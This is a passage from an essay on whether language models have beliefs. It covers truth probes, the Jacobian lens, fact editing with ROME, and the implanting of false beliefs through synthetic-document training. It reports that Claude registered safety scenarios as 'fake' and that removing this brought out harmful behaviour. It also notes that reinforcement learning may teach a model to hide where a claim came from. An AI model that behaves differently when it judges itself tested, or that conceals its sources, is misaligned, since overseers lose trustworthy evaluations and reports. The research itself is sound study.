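In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler gave an explanation much like the toy case. In several models they found one direction that separates true from false sentences whether or not the sentences contain "not", and a second that also separates them but reverses when the sentences contain "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the two directions.

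Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but other confounds are harder to remove. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and nearly all such sentences are also easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe that tracked any of these properties would be just as accurate as one that tracked truth. Truth and common opinion might differ on unsettled questions, such as whether humans have free will, but nobody can label the answers as true or false.

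### Coherence without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had already found a way to do without labels in 2022. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the fact that exactly one version must be true. Their probe turns its score into a probability between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the probability it gives to one version and p⁻ the probability it gives to the other, the loss for that pair is

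(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for giving 0.5 to everything, which would also make the first part zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while two values of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which would mean that both versions are probably true, give 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the resulting probes were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

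Burns's loss captures part of what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by coherence. They want a belief-like state to obey the rules of logic and probability, at least roughly, including for combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A probe should also give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup"; otherwise it would be measuring the wording rather than a view about the cup. Coherence can be tested without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to about one.

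But many things other than belief are also coherent. If most Westerners believe a sentence, most of them disbelieve its negation, so a probe for Western opinion could achieve a very low loss. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of an invented person called Alice to each question, and the method tended to find Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. Even if the method finds the right direction, the loss doesn't determine which end means "true", because exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves it unchanged. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes also performed poorly on negated sentences.

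### One direction or many

A probe is most valuable where nobody knows the answer, but we can rely on it there only if the model represents truth the same way across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call this uniformity, and admit that it is a practical requirement that most theories of belief don't impose. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject could still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe would have no single state to read. Uniformity doesn't guarantee belief, because a model could also represent how familiar a claim is the same way across subjects.

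In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found mixed evidence on uniformity. In some cases, the direction that separated true from false sentences about cities differed from the direction that did so for the same sentences with "not" added. They also found that probes for logically complex sentences worked better at later layers, as one would expect if a model has to evaluate A and B separately before it can evaluate "A and B".

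Since then, researchers have tested larger models and more kinds of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that the failures with negation depended more on the language model than on the probe. It compared models ranging from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B and found more consistent truth directions in the more capable ones, particularly across negation. However, it used a low standard for success, requiring only that a probe rank a random true sentence above a random false one more than half the time.

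*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they failed on sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so there is a general direction, though training on a single kind may miss it. The activations also contain directions that work for only one or a few kinds of truth. How well a probe worked on a new kind depended almost entirely on how closely its direction matched the direction for that kind.

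Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, also found that truth directions appeared in earlier layers for factual questions and in later ones for reasoning, and that probes worked better at some levels of difficulty than at others. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions considerably.

The effect of instructions is some evidence against the idea of a tag. A person who reads that penguins can fly doesn't usually need an instruction to disbelieve it. If a model's truth direction depends on such instructions, the probe may partly be measuring a judgment that the model makes because it was asked to. The 2026 results make it unlikely that one fixed direction works at every layer and for every prompt. But a researcher who trains a probe on varied sentences and accounts for the layer and the prompt can still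 learn a good deal about what a model treats as true.

### Whether the model relies on it

Use is the most important of the four criteria, because beliefs guide what a believer does. A probe might read some by-product in the activations accurately, coherently and on every subject, but if the model doesn't use that by-product, it isn't a belief. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to answer when someone asks how old she is.

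To test for it, researchers have to change the state and see what happens. Marks and Tegmark gave models true and false statements to classify, shifted the activations along the supposed truth direction, and measured the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false". The shift could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. Directions found by subtracting averages, as in the toy case, had a stronger effect than those found by more complicated methods.

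This shows that the model uses the state, but perhaps only to choose between the words "true" and "false". Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test. A model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Normally it recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend the newspaper, even though no one has asked it whether umbrellas work.

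Even an effect like that wouldn't be enough by itself, because goals, moods and plans also affect what a system does. If one changes a model's state for the word "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become a more likely next word than "are". Nobody can say as precisely what changing a belief should do. A deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will use them to write something different.

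The criteria can also favour different states. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, general directions, which are the most convenient for reading beliefs on many subjects, steered models less effectively than directions specific to one kind of truth.

### Words the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues defined the states they were looking for by their effects on what the model says, rather than first finding a readable state and then checking whether the model used it. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

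For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the activations at the final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand varied texts:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the grid of numbers the model uses to turn final activations into words, gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model is ready to say if an occasion arises, even if it never does. The averaging removes the effects of any particular text. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J, and they call the part of the activations it picks out the J-space. The J-space usually holds no more than about 25 words at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

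Researchers gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, though it was in neither the text nor the answer. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

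Swapping the animals worked only at an earlier layer than swapping the numbers did. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs, and that the direction for "spider" doesn't simply contain some of the direction for "8".

A model can use the same state to answer different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" in the J-space during questions about France's capital, language and continent produced the answers for China in all three cases. The method was less reliable for other subjects. Of 192 exchanges involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the predicted answer, and doubling the strength of the exchange raised the number to 101. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the J-space, and exchanges of number words were particularly unreliable.

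Another experiment shows that information can be readable in a model even when the model doesn't rely on it. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-space whichever task it was then given. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, the model answered that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Without the replacement, a probe would have found "Spanish" during all of these tasks, even though continuing the passage didn't depend on it.

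Sometimes a model uses information that doesn't appear in the J-space. When one model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When someone asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". After researchers replaced the forties with the sixties, it answered "65".

This is close to Stich's distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states. When the model only has to break a line, its information about length is like a grammar rule that a speaker follows unconsciously. When the model is asked about the length, it can report the same information and reason with it. Unlike Stich's grammar rule, this information can change from a subdoxastic state to something like a belief without anyone telling the model the answer.

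When researchers suppressed the strongest contents of the J-space, performance on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. Anthropic reports in its summary that recalling simple facts doesn't need the J-space either, although performance on free-answer trivia questions did fall in the experiments. So a model might say that Paris is the capital of France without using the J-space. Planning a week in France that avoids the capital is more likely to depend on it, because the model first has to work out which city to leave out.

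These are the strongest demonstrations so far that a model uses its inner states in a belief-like way. However, most of the states represent concepts rather than propositions. Changing "France" to "China" makes the model answer a question about a different country, rather than making it believe that Beijing is the capital of France. The spider example is closer to belief, because the model has in effect judged that the animal that spins webs is a spider, and the exchange replaces this judgement with a false one.

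### Paris against New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tested what happens when two answers compete. Suppose a model reads "According to the Encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York", and then has to name the capital. It reasons in writing before giving a final answer. The researchers treat the representations of Paris and New York that form before that answer as competing beliefs.

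To measure them, the researchers copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in those activations. They repeated this for many layers and tokens, and defined the dominance of Paris as the share of cases in which it was present. Subtracting the dominance of New York gives a number between −1 and 1, which is positive when Paris, the answer the model gives when nobody misleads it, is present more often.

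For Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, the median over 300 factual questions was as follows:

| What the prompt added | Median difference in dominance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| The wrong answer, in an unrelated statement | 0.34 |
| The wrong answer, attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 |
| The wrong answer, attributed to a reliable source | −0.40 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 |
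| The wrong answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 |

Just mentioning New York made little difference, so the measure isn't only responding to words in the prompt. It also tracked the final answer. Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern but was harder to shift, and its median stayed positive throughout.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then strengthened the losing answer by adding activations that encoded it at intervals during the reasoning. The gap between the scores for the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer they strengthened. Chance would be 50%, so these states influence the decision. But the gap can move without changing the answer, so the figures don't measure how often the added activations changed it.

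There was also some evidence that models can detect these states. Gemma was given 30 examples labelled with a number from 1 to 3, with no explanation of what the numbers meant. It then correctly guessed its own level of dominance on factual questions 42% to 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. With activations for the wrong answer added and the text unchanged, Gemma reported a high level for that answer on 47% of questions, up from 17%.

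The measure follows a model's written reasoning, so it may partly reflect what the model is writing about rather than what it believes. For example, it could pick up New York while the model spends three sentences explaining why New York can't be the capital. Averaging over the whole text reduces the influence of passing mentions, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the measure with what the model wrote.

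### Whose truth is it?

Gemma's reaction to different sources is what one would expect of belief, since an encyclopedia is better evidence than an anonymous post. An order to treat the user as authoritative gives no new evidence about France, so one would not expect it to change a belief, yet it moved the measure further than the difference between the two sources did. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance, which means adopting a claim as a premise for some purpose. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she defends him, but privately doubt it. At least part of what this experiment measured looks like acceptance.

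The results on truth directions raise a similar doubt. Probes trained on ordinary facts also work on fictional truths, such as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street." So they may track whether a sentence is correct by the standard that applies to it, rather than whether it is true of the world. The experiment with Alice shows that a probe can even track one speaker's opinion.

Some of the words in the J-space suggest that a model can have a view of its own, beyond representing what some text or speaker held true. When Claude played a character other than itself, words marking its lines as fictional appeared there. In some safety tests, "fake" appeared while Claude was reading the scenario, and removing such words could bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent. This suggests that Claude took the scenario to be unreal and acted on that assumption, whatever the text claimed. These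 signs come largely from later training. In the base model, the J-space doesn't favour the assistant's perspective over anyone else's.

It is harder to rule out that a state represents what people commonly say. If a model's truth direction classes the popular error "bats are blind" as false, the direction isn't tracking popular opinion. But it could still be tracking reliable sources, which say that bats can see. Researchers can test for this by letting the model get evidence of its own that contradicts a source. Suppose a program's documentation says that a command deletes a file, but the model runs the command and the file is still there. If the state then changes, and the model stops relying on the command, the state represents something about the command and not about the documentation.

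Current evidence shows that models have inner states that represent concepts and that they use in reasoning. Some of these states, like the judgement about the spider or the assessment that a scenario is fake, are good candidates for occurrent beliefs. There is less evidence for a general truth tag. Models have directions that separate true from false over a wide range of sentences, but these directions vary with the prompt, fail to detect some lies, and have weaker effects than more specialised ones.

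### A log of what a model thinks

Chalmers's proposed thought logger would need more than a truth tag, because it has to record goals as well as beliefs. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning the game, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself. Ideally, it would also link each entry to the reasons for it. Existing methods each supply a part:

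| Method | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probes | Whether the model treats a given sentence as true | Someone must choose the sentence and label others for training; no goals |
| Probes that combine parts | Simple propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy | Anything beyond the kinds of names and relations in the training set |
| Sparse autoencoders | A long, open-ended list of active concepts | How the concepts combine, and the attitude taken to them |
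| Written reasoning | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Any guarantee that it is complete or gives the real reasons |
| The Jacobian lens | Words that the model is ready to say and often reasons with | The same as for sparse autoencoders, and concepts that need several words |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a short list of active units from a very large set. Chalmers discusses one for Claude 3 Sonnet that had 34 million units, with about a hundred active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own units. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic. Sycophancy seems to be a trait of the model at that moment and not something it was thinking about, so such a unit wouldn't belong in a log of the model's thoughts.

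Chalmers's draft dates from January 2025, so it doesn't cover the Jacobian lens, which takes little compute to run and doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. But the lens doesn't solve the problem he considers most serious, which is that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that means to kill humans and in one that means not to. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. When "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together in the J-space, the list doesn't show how the model connects them, or whether it is asserting that spiders have eight legs, denying it or only considering it.

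## Changing a single belief

Engineers can look for a belief in a model's activations, and they can also try to give the model a new one. On the view called propositional modularity, common sense treats beliefs as separate states. We ordinarily think that people gain and lose beliefs one at a time and draw the consequences. If Asha learns that the Lyon train now leaves from platform 6, she goes to platform 6 and tells her friend to meet her there, but her opinions about snails and France stay the same.

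If an engineer could change a network's answers about one matter, along with whatever follows from them, and leave everything else the same, that would be good evidence that the network has separate belief states. If the network only learned to produce a new sentence, it would have gained a verbal habit.

### Overwriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known early attempt in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact, using a method they called causal tracing. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it normally completes with "Seattle". Next they added random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. Then they repeated the noisy run but restored one activation from the normal run.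 If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation carried much of what the model needed.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token by itself. Meng and colleagues concluded that these parts work as a memory, in which the pattern for "Space Needle" is a key and the weights turn it into a value that carries what the model has learned about the Space Needle.

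Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, alters one grid of weights W so that a chosen key k gives a new value v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value the weights currently produce. C summarises the keys the layer receives from ordinary text, and using it keeps the change away from directions shared by many other subjects.

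The unit with two weights from the argument about distributed networks shows how this works. Its weights, 3 and 1, give 4 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for the input (1, −1). Suppose we want the second answer to be 6. If we ignore C, the formula adds (6 − 2)/2 × (1, −1), which is (2, −2), so the new weights are 5 and −1:

5 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 4

5 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 6

Both weights have changed, but the first answer hasn't. The answer for an input that overlaps with both inputs, such as (1, 0), does change, from 3 to 5. A real layer handles a great many subjects with overlapping keys, so an edit will disturb some of them.

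Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements. An edit passed if the model now gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both for the original prompt and for rephrasings of it. It also had to leave similar subjects alone. For GPT-2 XL, the percentages were:

| | New answer, original prompt | New answer, rephrased prompt | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
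| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Some edits also had effects beyond the edited fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. Its description of the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy did not change.

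Yet ROME edits work in one direction only, as the reversal curse would lead us to expect. Changing which city the Space Needle is in doesn't change what the model names as Seattle's landmark, so the engineer has to make two edits for what we would call one fact. People also learn new facts all day without losing other abilities, but when engineers make many edits one after another, the model's other abilities gradually decay, and ROME sometimes caused a sudden collapse.

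### Success in the wrong place

Changing a fact by editing certain weights does not prove that the fact was stored in those weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already stated correctly. ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6. If successful edits showed where facts were stored, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts that causal tracing locates there.

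Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a model stores a fact did little to predict which layer to edit to change it. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the range of layers that editing methods target, but the edits worked on them anyway. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

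One reason is that ROME achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible rise in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, but it also undermines the claim that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored, because a fact stored in one place can't be in all of those layers. An edit may change the answer without replacing a stored record, just as a station manager can send Asha to the wrong platform by hanging a misleading sign at the bottom of the stairs while the timetable stays correct.

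Hase and colleagues got similar results with other tracing methods, editing methods and models. This makes it harder for a defender of localised storage to blame causal tracing, which measures where activations carry the information during a run and may miss where the weights store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the network had a separate state for the fact before the edit.

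### Moving the Eiffel Tower

On their project page, Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from repeating the words by rote. As an example, they use a small edit to teach GPT-J that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and they say the model then applies this fact in very different contexts. The forum post *But is it really in Rome*, which examines ROME's limitations, mentions a well-known output in which the edited model puts the tower right across from St Peter's Basilica.

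This sounds like someone who has worked out what is near the tower's new site. But a model that had merely linked "Eiffel Tower" to "Rome" might produce the same sentence, since texts about Rome often mention St Peter's. To tell the two apart, one needs questions further from the edit, including some whose answers should stay the same:

| Question | Answer if the tower is in Rome | Should it change? |
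|---|---|---|
| Which city should I fly to if I want to climb it? | Rome | yes |
| What language will the street signs around it be in? | Italian | yes |
| Which currency will I need there? | Euros | no |
| Which currency did visitors need there in 1990? | Lire, not francs | yes |
| Which famous buildings can I combine it with on foot? | Ones in Rome, not Les Invalides | yes |
| What is the tallest structure in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower | yes |
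| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | no |
| How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | About 330 metres | no |

Asking which currency a visitor to the Eiffel Tower needs today can't show whether the edit has spread, because France and Italy both use the euro. Asking about 1990 is a much better test, because France then used the franc and Italy the lira. If a model places the tower in Rome but still answers with francs, it has learned only a sentence that doesn't combine with its other information, much as a rule of grammar never combines with the beliefs of Stich's English speaker. If the model also moves the Louvre to Rome, the edit has spread too far.

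If a model's belief is changed so that it thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, some related questions have no single correct answer. One is whether the tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. If someone later moved it to Rome, it was. If it has always stood in Rome, either the fair was held somewhere else or the tower had another purpose. The new belief doesn't determine which history the model should accept, so either is acceptable as long as the model doesn't mix them.

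Researchers have built test sets, such as RippleEdits by Roi Cohen and colleagues, to check whether an edit also changes related facts as it should. The most thorough comparison of editing with other methods, however, tests whole stories rather than single statements.

### Forty thousand documents about cake

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deeply a model believes something that researchers have implanted in it. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background and likely consequences. This takes care of questions like the one about the World's Fair. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

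- **Events after the model's training data ended**, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- **Conceivable but false earlier events**, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- **Subtle technical falsehoods**, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Egregious falsehoods**, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

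Slocum and colleagues then compared three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to believe these claims. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes documents that take the claim for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and the target model trains on them. They used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

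They measured depth in three ways. The first was whether the claim affected the model's answers to related questions. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested this indirectly by having the model write code for a smart oven, asking it about safety rules in commercial kitchens, or having it estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Ovens wear out faster at higher temperatures, so a model that believes the claim should give a higher estimate.

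Models given the persuasive prompt and models trained on documents both used the false claims in this sort of task, except for many of the egregious ones. Belief in the new law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest, and making more edits for each claim didn't reliably help. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, because methods of this kind work on short statements like "the capital of France is Paris", and the researchers had to split each story into single sentences. The limitation still matters, though, because a believer can take in a whole story.

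The second measure was resistance to challenge. Slocum and colleagues told models that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the false claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions. Under these challenges the persuasive prompt stopped working, and models that had gone along with the claim often dropped it. Philosophers would call their earlier attitude acceptance rather than belief. Models trained on documents mostly kept the claim and often tried to persuade Claude of it. Longer reasoning made hardly any difference. With up to 1,200 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-32B changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

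Lastly, they tested whether the model represented the new claim the way it represents ordinary knowledge. Probes they had trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. This happened with both documents and prompts, although prompted models gave up the claim under pressure. A standard truth probe therefore doesn't distinguish a belief from a premise that a model has adopted temporarily.

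In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and searched for any direction that separated the false from the true. They tested each direction on a topic left out of the search to see whether it worked generally. They could pick out most of the false claims. But among the claims implanted with documents, they missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

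A probe may be able to detect an implanted belief even if the model does not disbelieve it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the successful probe seems to have relied partly on a feature for how normal a text is. It also relied on a feature for hypothetical scenarios, which is harder to reconcile with the model fully believing the implanted claim.

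### Gravity, taught and disowned

The documents worked least well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. Yet when the researchers asked it what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as the error. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case of believing that gravity follows an inverse cube law, much like the case of Geraldine and her son.

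Measures of depth generally suit his theory because they give graded scores rather than a yes or no, and a claim can score high on one measure and low on another. A representationalist can accommodate these results by saying that the model has stored two conflicting laws and that the wording of the question determines which it retrieves. That may be true, but the behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer this explanation, and testing it would require looking inside the model.

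The more likely the model considered a false claim before training, the more deeply the claim tended to take hold, with r² near 0.6 for most measures. So the new claim competes with what the model has already learned, as one would expect if the model's beliefs are connected. People are also harder to persuade of claims that conflict with many of their other beliefs.

In other respects, the model acquired the claims in a way that looks nothing like persuasion. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the model readily identified such documents as untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted the claims, and the notice weakened only the egregious ones. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. In Engel's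 terms this is drill rather than inquiry, but the pretraining that taught the model that Paris is the capital of France is also drill.

The only effective defence was to train the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. When the researchers then removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claim, because it had learned only to pretend.

### A false fact in the prompt

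Changing beliefs with synthetic documents takes a lot of compute, because every new claim needs its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe whatever someone wrote in a labelled slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims. Each document followed a prompt with that document's claim in the slot. Then they put claims the model had never seen into the slot.

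On simple questions, the original model used such a claim as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000. On more practical tasks, such as fixing code, the model still cited the prompt in many answers. So Sutradhar and Roger added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the model for using the claim and never mentioning the slot. As they point out, this may teach a model to hide where it got the claim instead of making it believe the claim.

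They then challenged the models twice in a row. A user first asked whether the model was sure, since reliable sources said otherwise, and then reported having checked authoritative references and told the model to correct itself. Over 80 claims, with four conversations about each, the models still asserted the false claim at the end this often:

| Model | Still holds the claim after two rebuttals |
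|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% |
| Trained on documents with claims in the prompt | 47% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 55% |

Models trained on documents about one particular claim resisted better than either. Egregious claims were again weak, and so were claims about events after the model's training data ended, though these had been the easiest to implant in the earlier study. The model had no information about these events except what was in the slot, so it tended to say that it had read about them there.

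Keeping an answer after a rebuttal is a sign of belief only if the model would have changed it given good evidence, and the only evidence in these rebuttals was a report of what other sources say. Some answers suggest that the models would explain away almost anything. After one model had read that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, a user told it that Apple's own website gave the place and year as Cupertino and 1976. The model invented a 2006 rebranding to explain the confusion.

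Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to see whether words such as "false" and "mistaken" became active after a model had read the claim. They counted how many of the ten strongest words were of this kind. The original model averaged 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones, while the model trained with claims in the prompt averaged 0.013 and 0.010. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting its own output. But training also lowered the count for other false statements in the model's instructions, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may just have become less critical of its instructions.

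Model size may also matter. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with the claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so most of what looked like belief was the model following its prompt.

### One belief or a change of outlook?

We can use the tests of spread to separate belief from verbal habit. Slocum and colleagues varied how many kinds of document they trained on while keeping the total at 40,000. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original story answered direct questions about cakes roughly as well as one trained on varied documents, but it did much worse on tasks that required it to use the claim.

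Yet a claim's spread across many answers doesn't prove that they all come from a single stored state. The documents mention many consequences of the claim, so a model could learn many narrow habits from them, such as one for recipes and another for ovens. Estimates that take several steps make this less likely, because the documents can't cover everything. A better test for a representationalist would be to correct the trained model on just one point. If a little further training taught it to write 350°F in recipes and its oven code changed too, that would suggest a common source. If the code still used 450°F, the habits would be separate.

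The training also probably changes more than one belief. Subtracting the change in the weights always undoes it, but that doesn't show that only one belief changed unless the weight change contains only the new claim, and it seems to contain much more. In its simplest form, training on synthetic documents led models to bring up the implanted topic in conversations where it didn't belong, and Slocum and colleagues mixed in ordinary web pages partly to reduce this.

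Sutradhar and Roger found that teaching a model one falsehood had a stranger side effect, making it much readier to believe in invented things it had never been told about. They asked models whether various minerals, rivers and treaties were real or fictional, including some they had made up, such as a mineral called "orrenite". The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. In models that had each trained on documents about a single false claim, the average was 0.343, although they were as confident as before about things that do exist.

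## Belief as forecast

The minerals and rivers that Sutradhar and Roger made up don't exist, so anyone can calculate how far off a model's probabilities for them were. On one view, to believe something is just to hold a prediction that can be scored against experience. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) adopts the slogan "a belief is a prediction" and describes learning as the revision of beliefs.

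Treating beliefs as forecasts seems to suit neural networks, because they are already trained by scoring their predictions. But a prediction can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so it matters what a network is predicting.

### From bets to penalties

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti a few years later measured credences by bets. Suppose a ticket pays €10 if it rains tomorrow. If Asha is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at €7, her credence in rain is 0.7.

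Asha has a reason to name an honest price if she must name it before an opponent decides whether she buys or sells. If she says €9, the opponent can make her buy the ticket for €2 more than she thinks it is worth, and if she says €5, the opponent can make her sell it for €2 less. Bets also show why credences should obey the laws of probability. If Asha would pay €7 for the ticket on rain and €5 for a ticket on no rain, she can be sold both for €12, although the pair is certain to return only €10.

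Ramsey knew that money is a poor measure, since an extra €10 matters less to the rich than to the poor and some people dislike gambling. A scoring rule avoids the need for an opponent. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950, as a check on weather forecasts:

penalty = (r − o)²

Here r is the reported probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain and reports 0.7, she expects a penalty of

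0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If she reports 0.9 to sound more confident, she expects

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

For any credence p, the expected penalty works out as p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest when r equals p. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were just the distance between the report and the outcome, the same forecaster would do best to claim certainty:

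| Report, with a credence of 0.7 | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The logarithmic penalty is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Its expected value is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which has zero slope only at r = p, so this rule is proper too. The pretraining loss is this same penalty, with the next token as the event.

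A proper scoring rule draws out a credence that a person already has, but training a network with one shapes the probability the network gives a token, pushing it towards the share of cases in which that token comes next.

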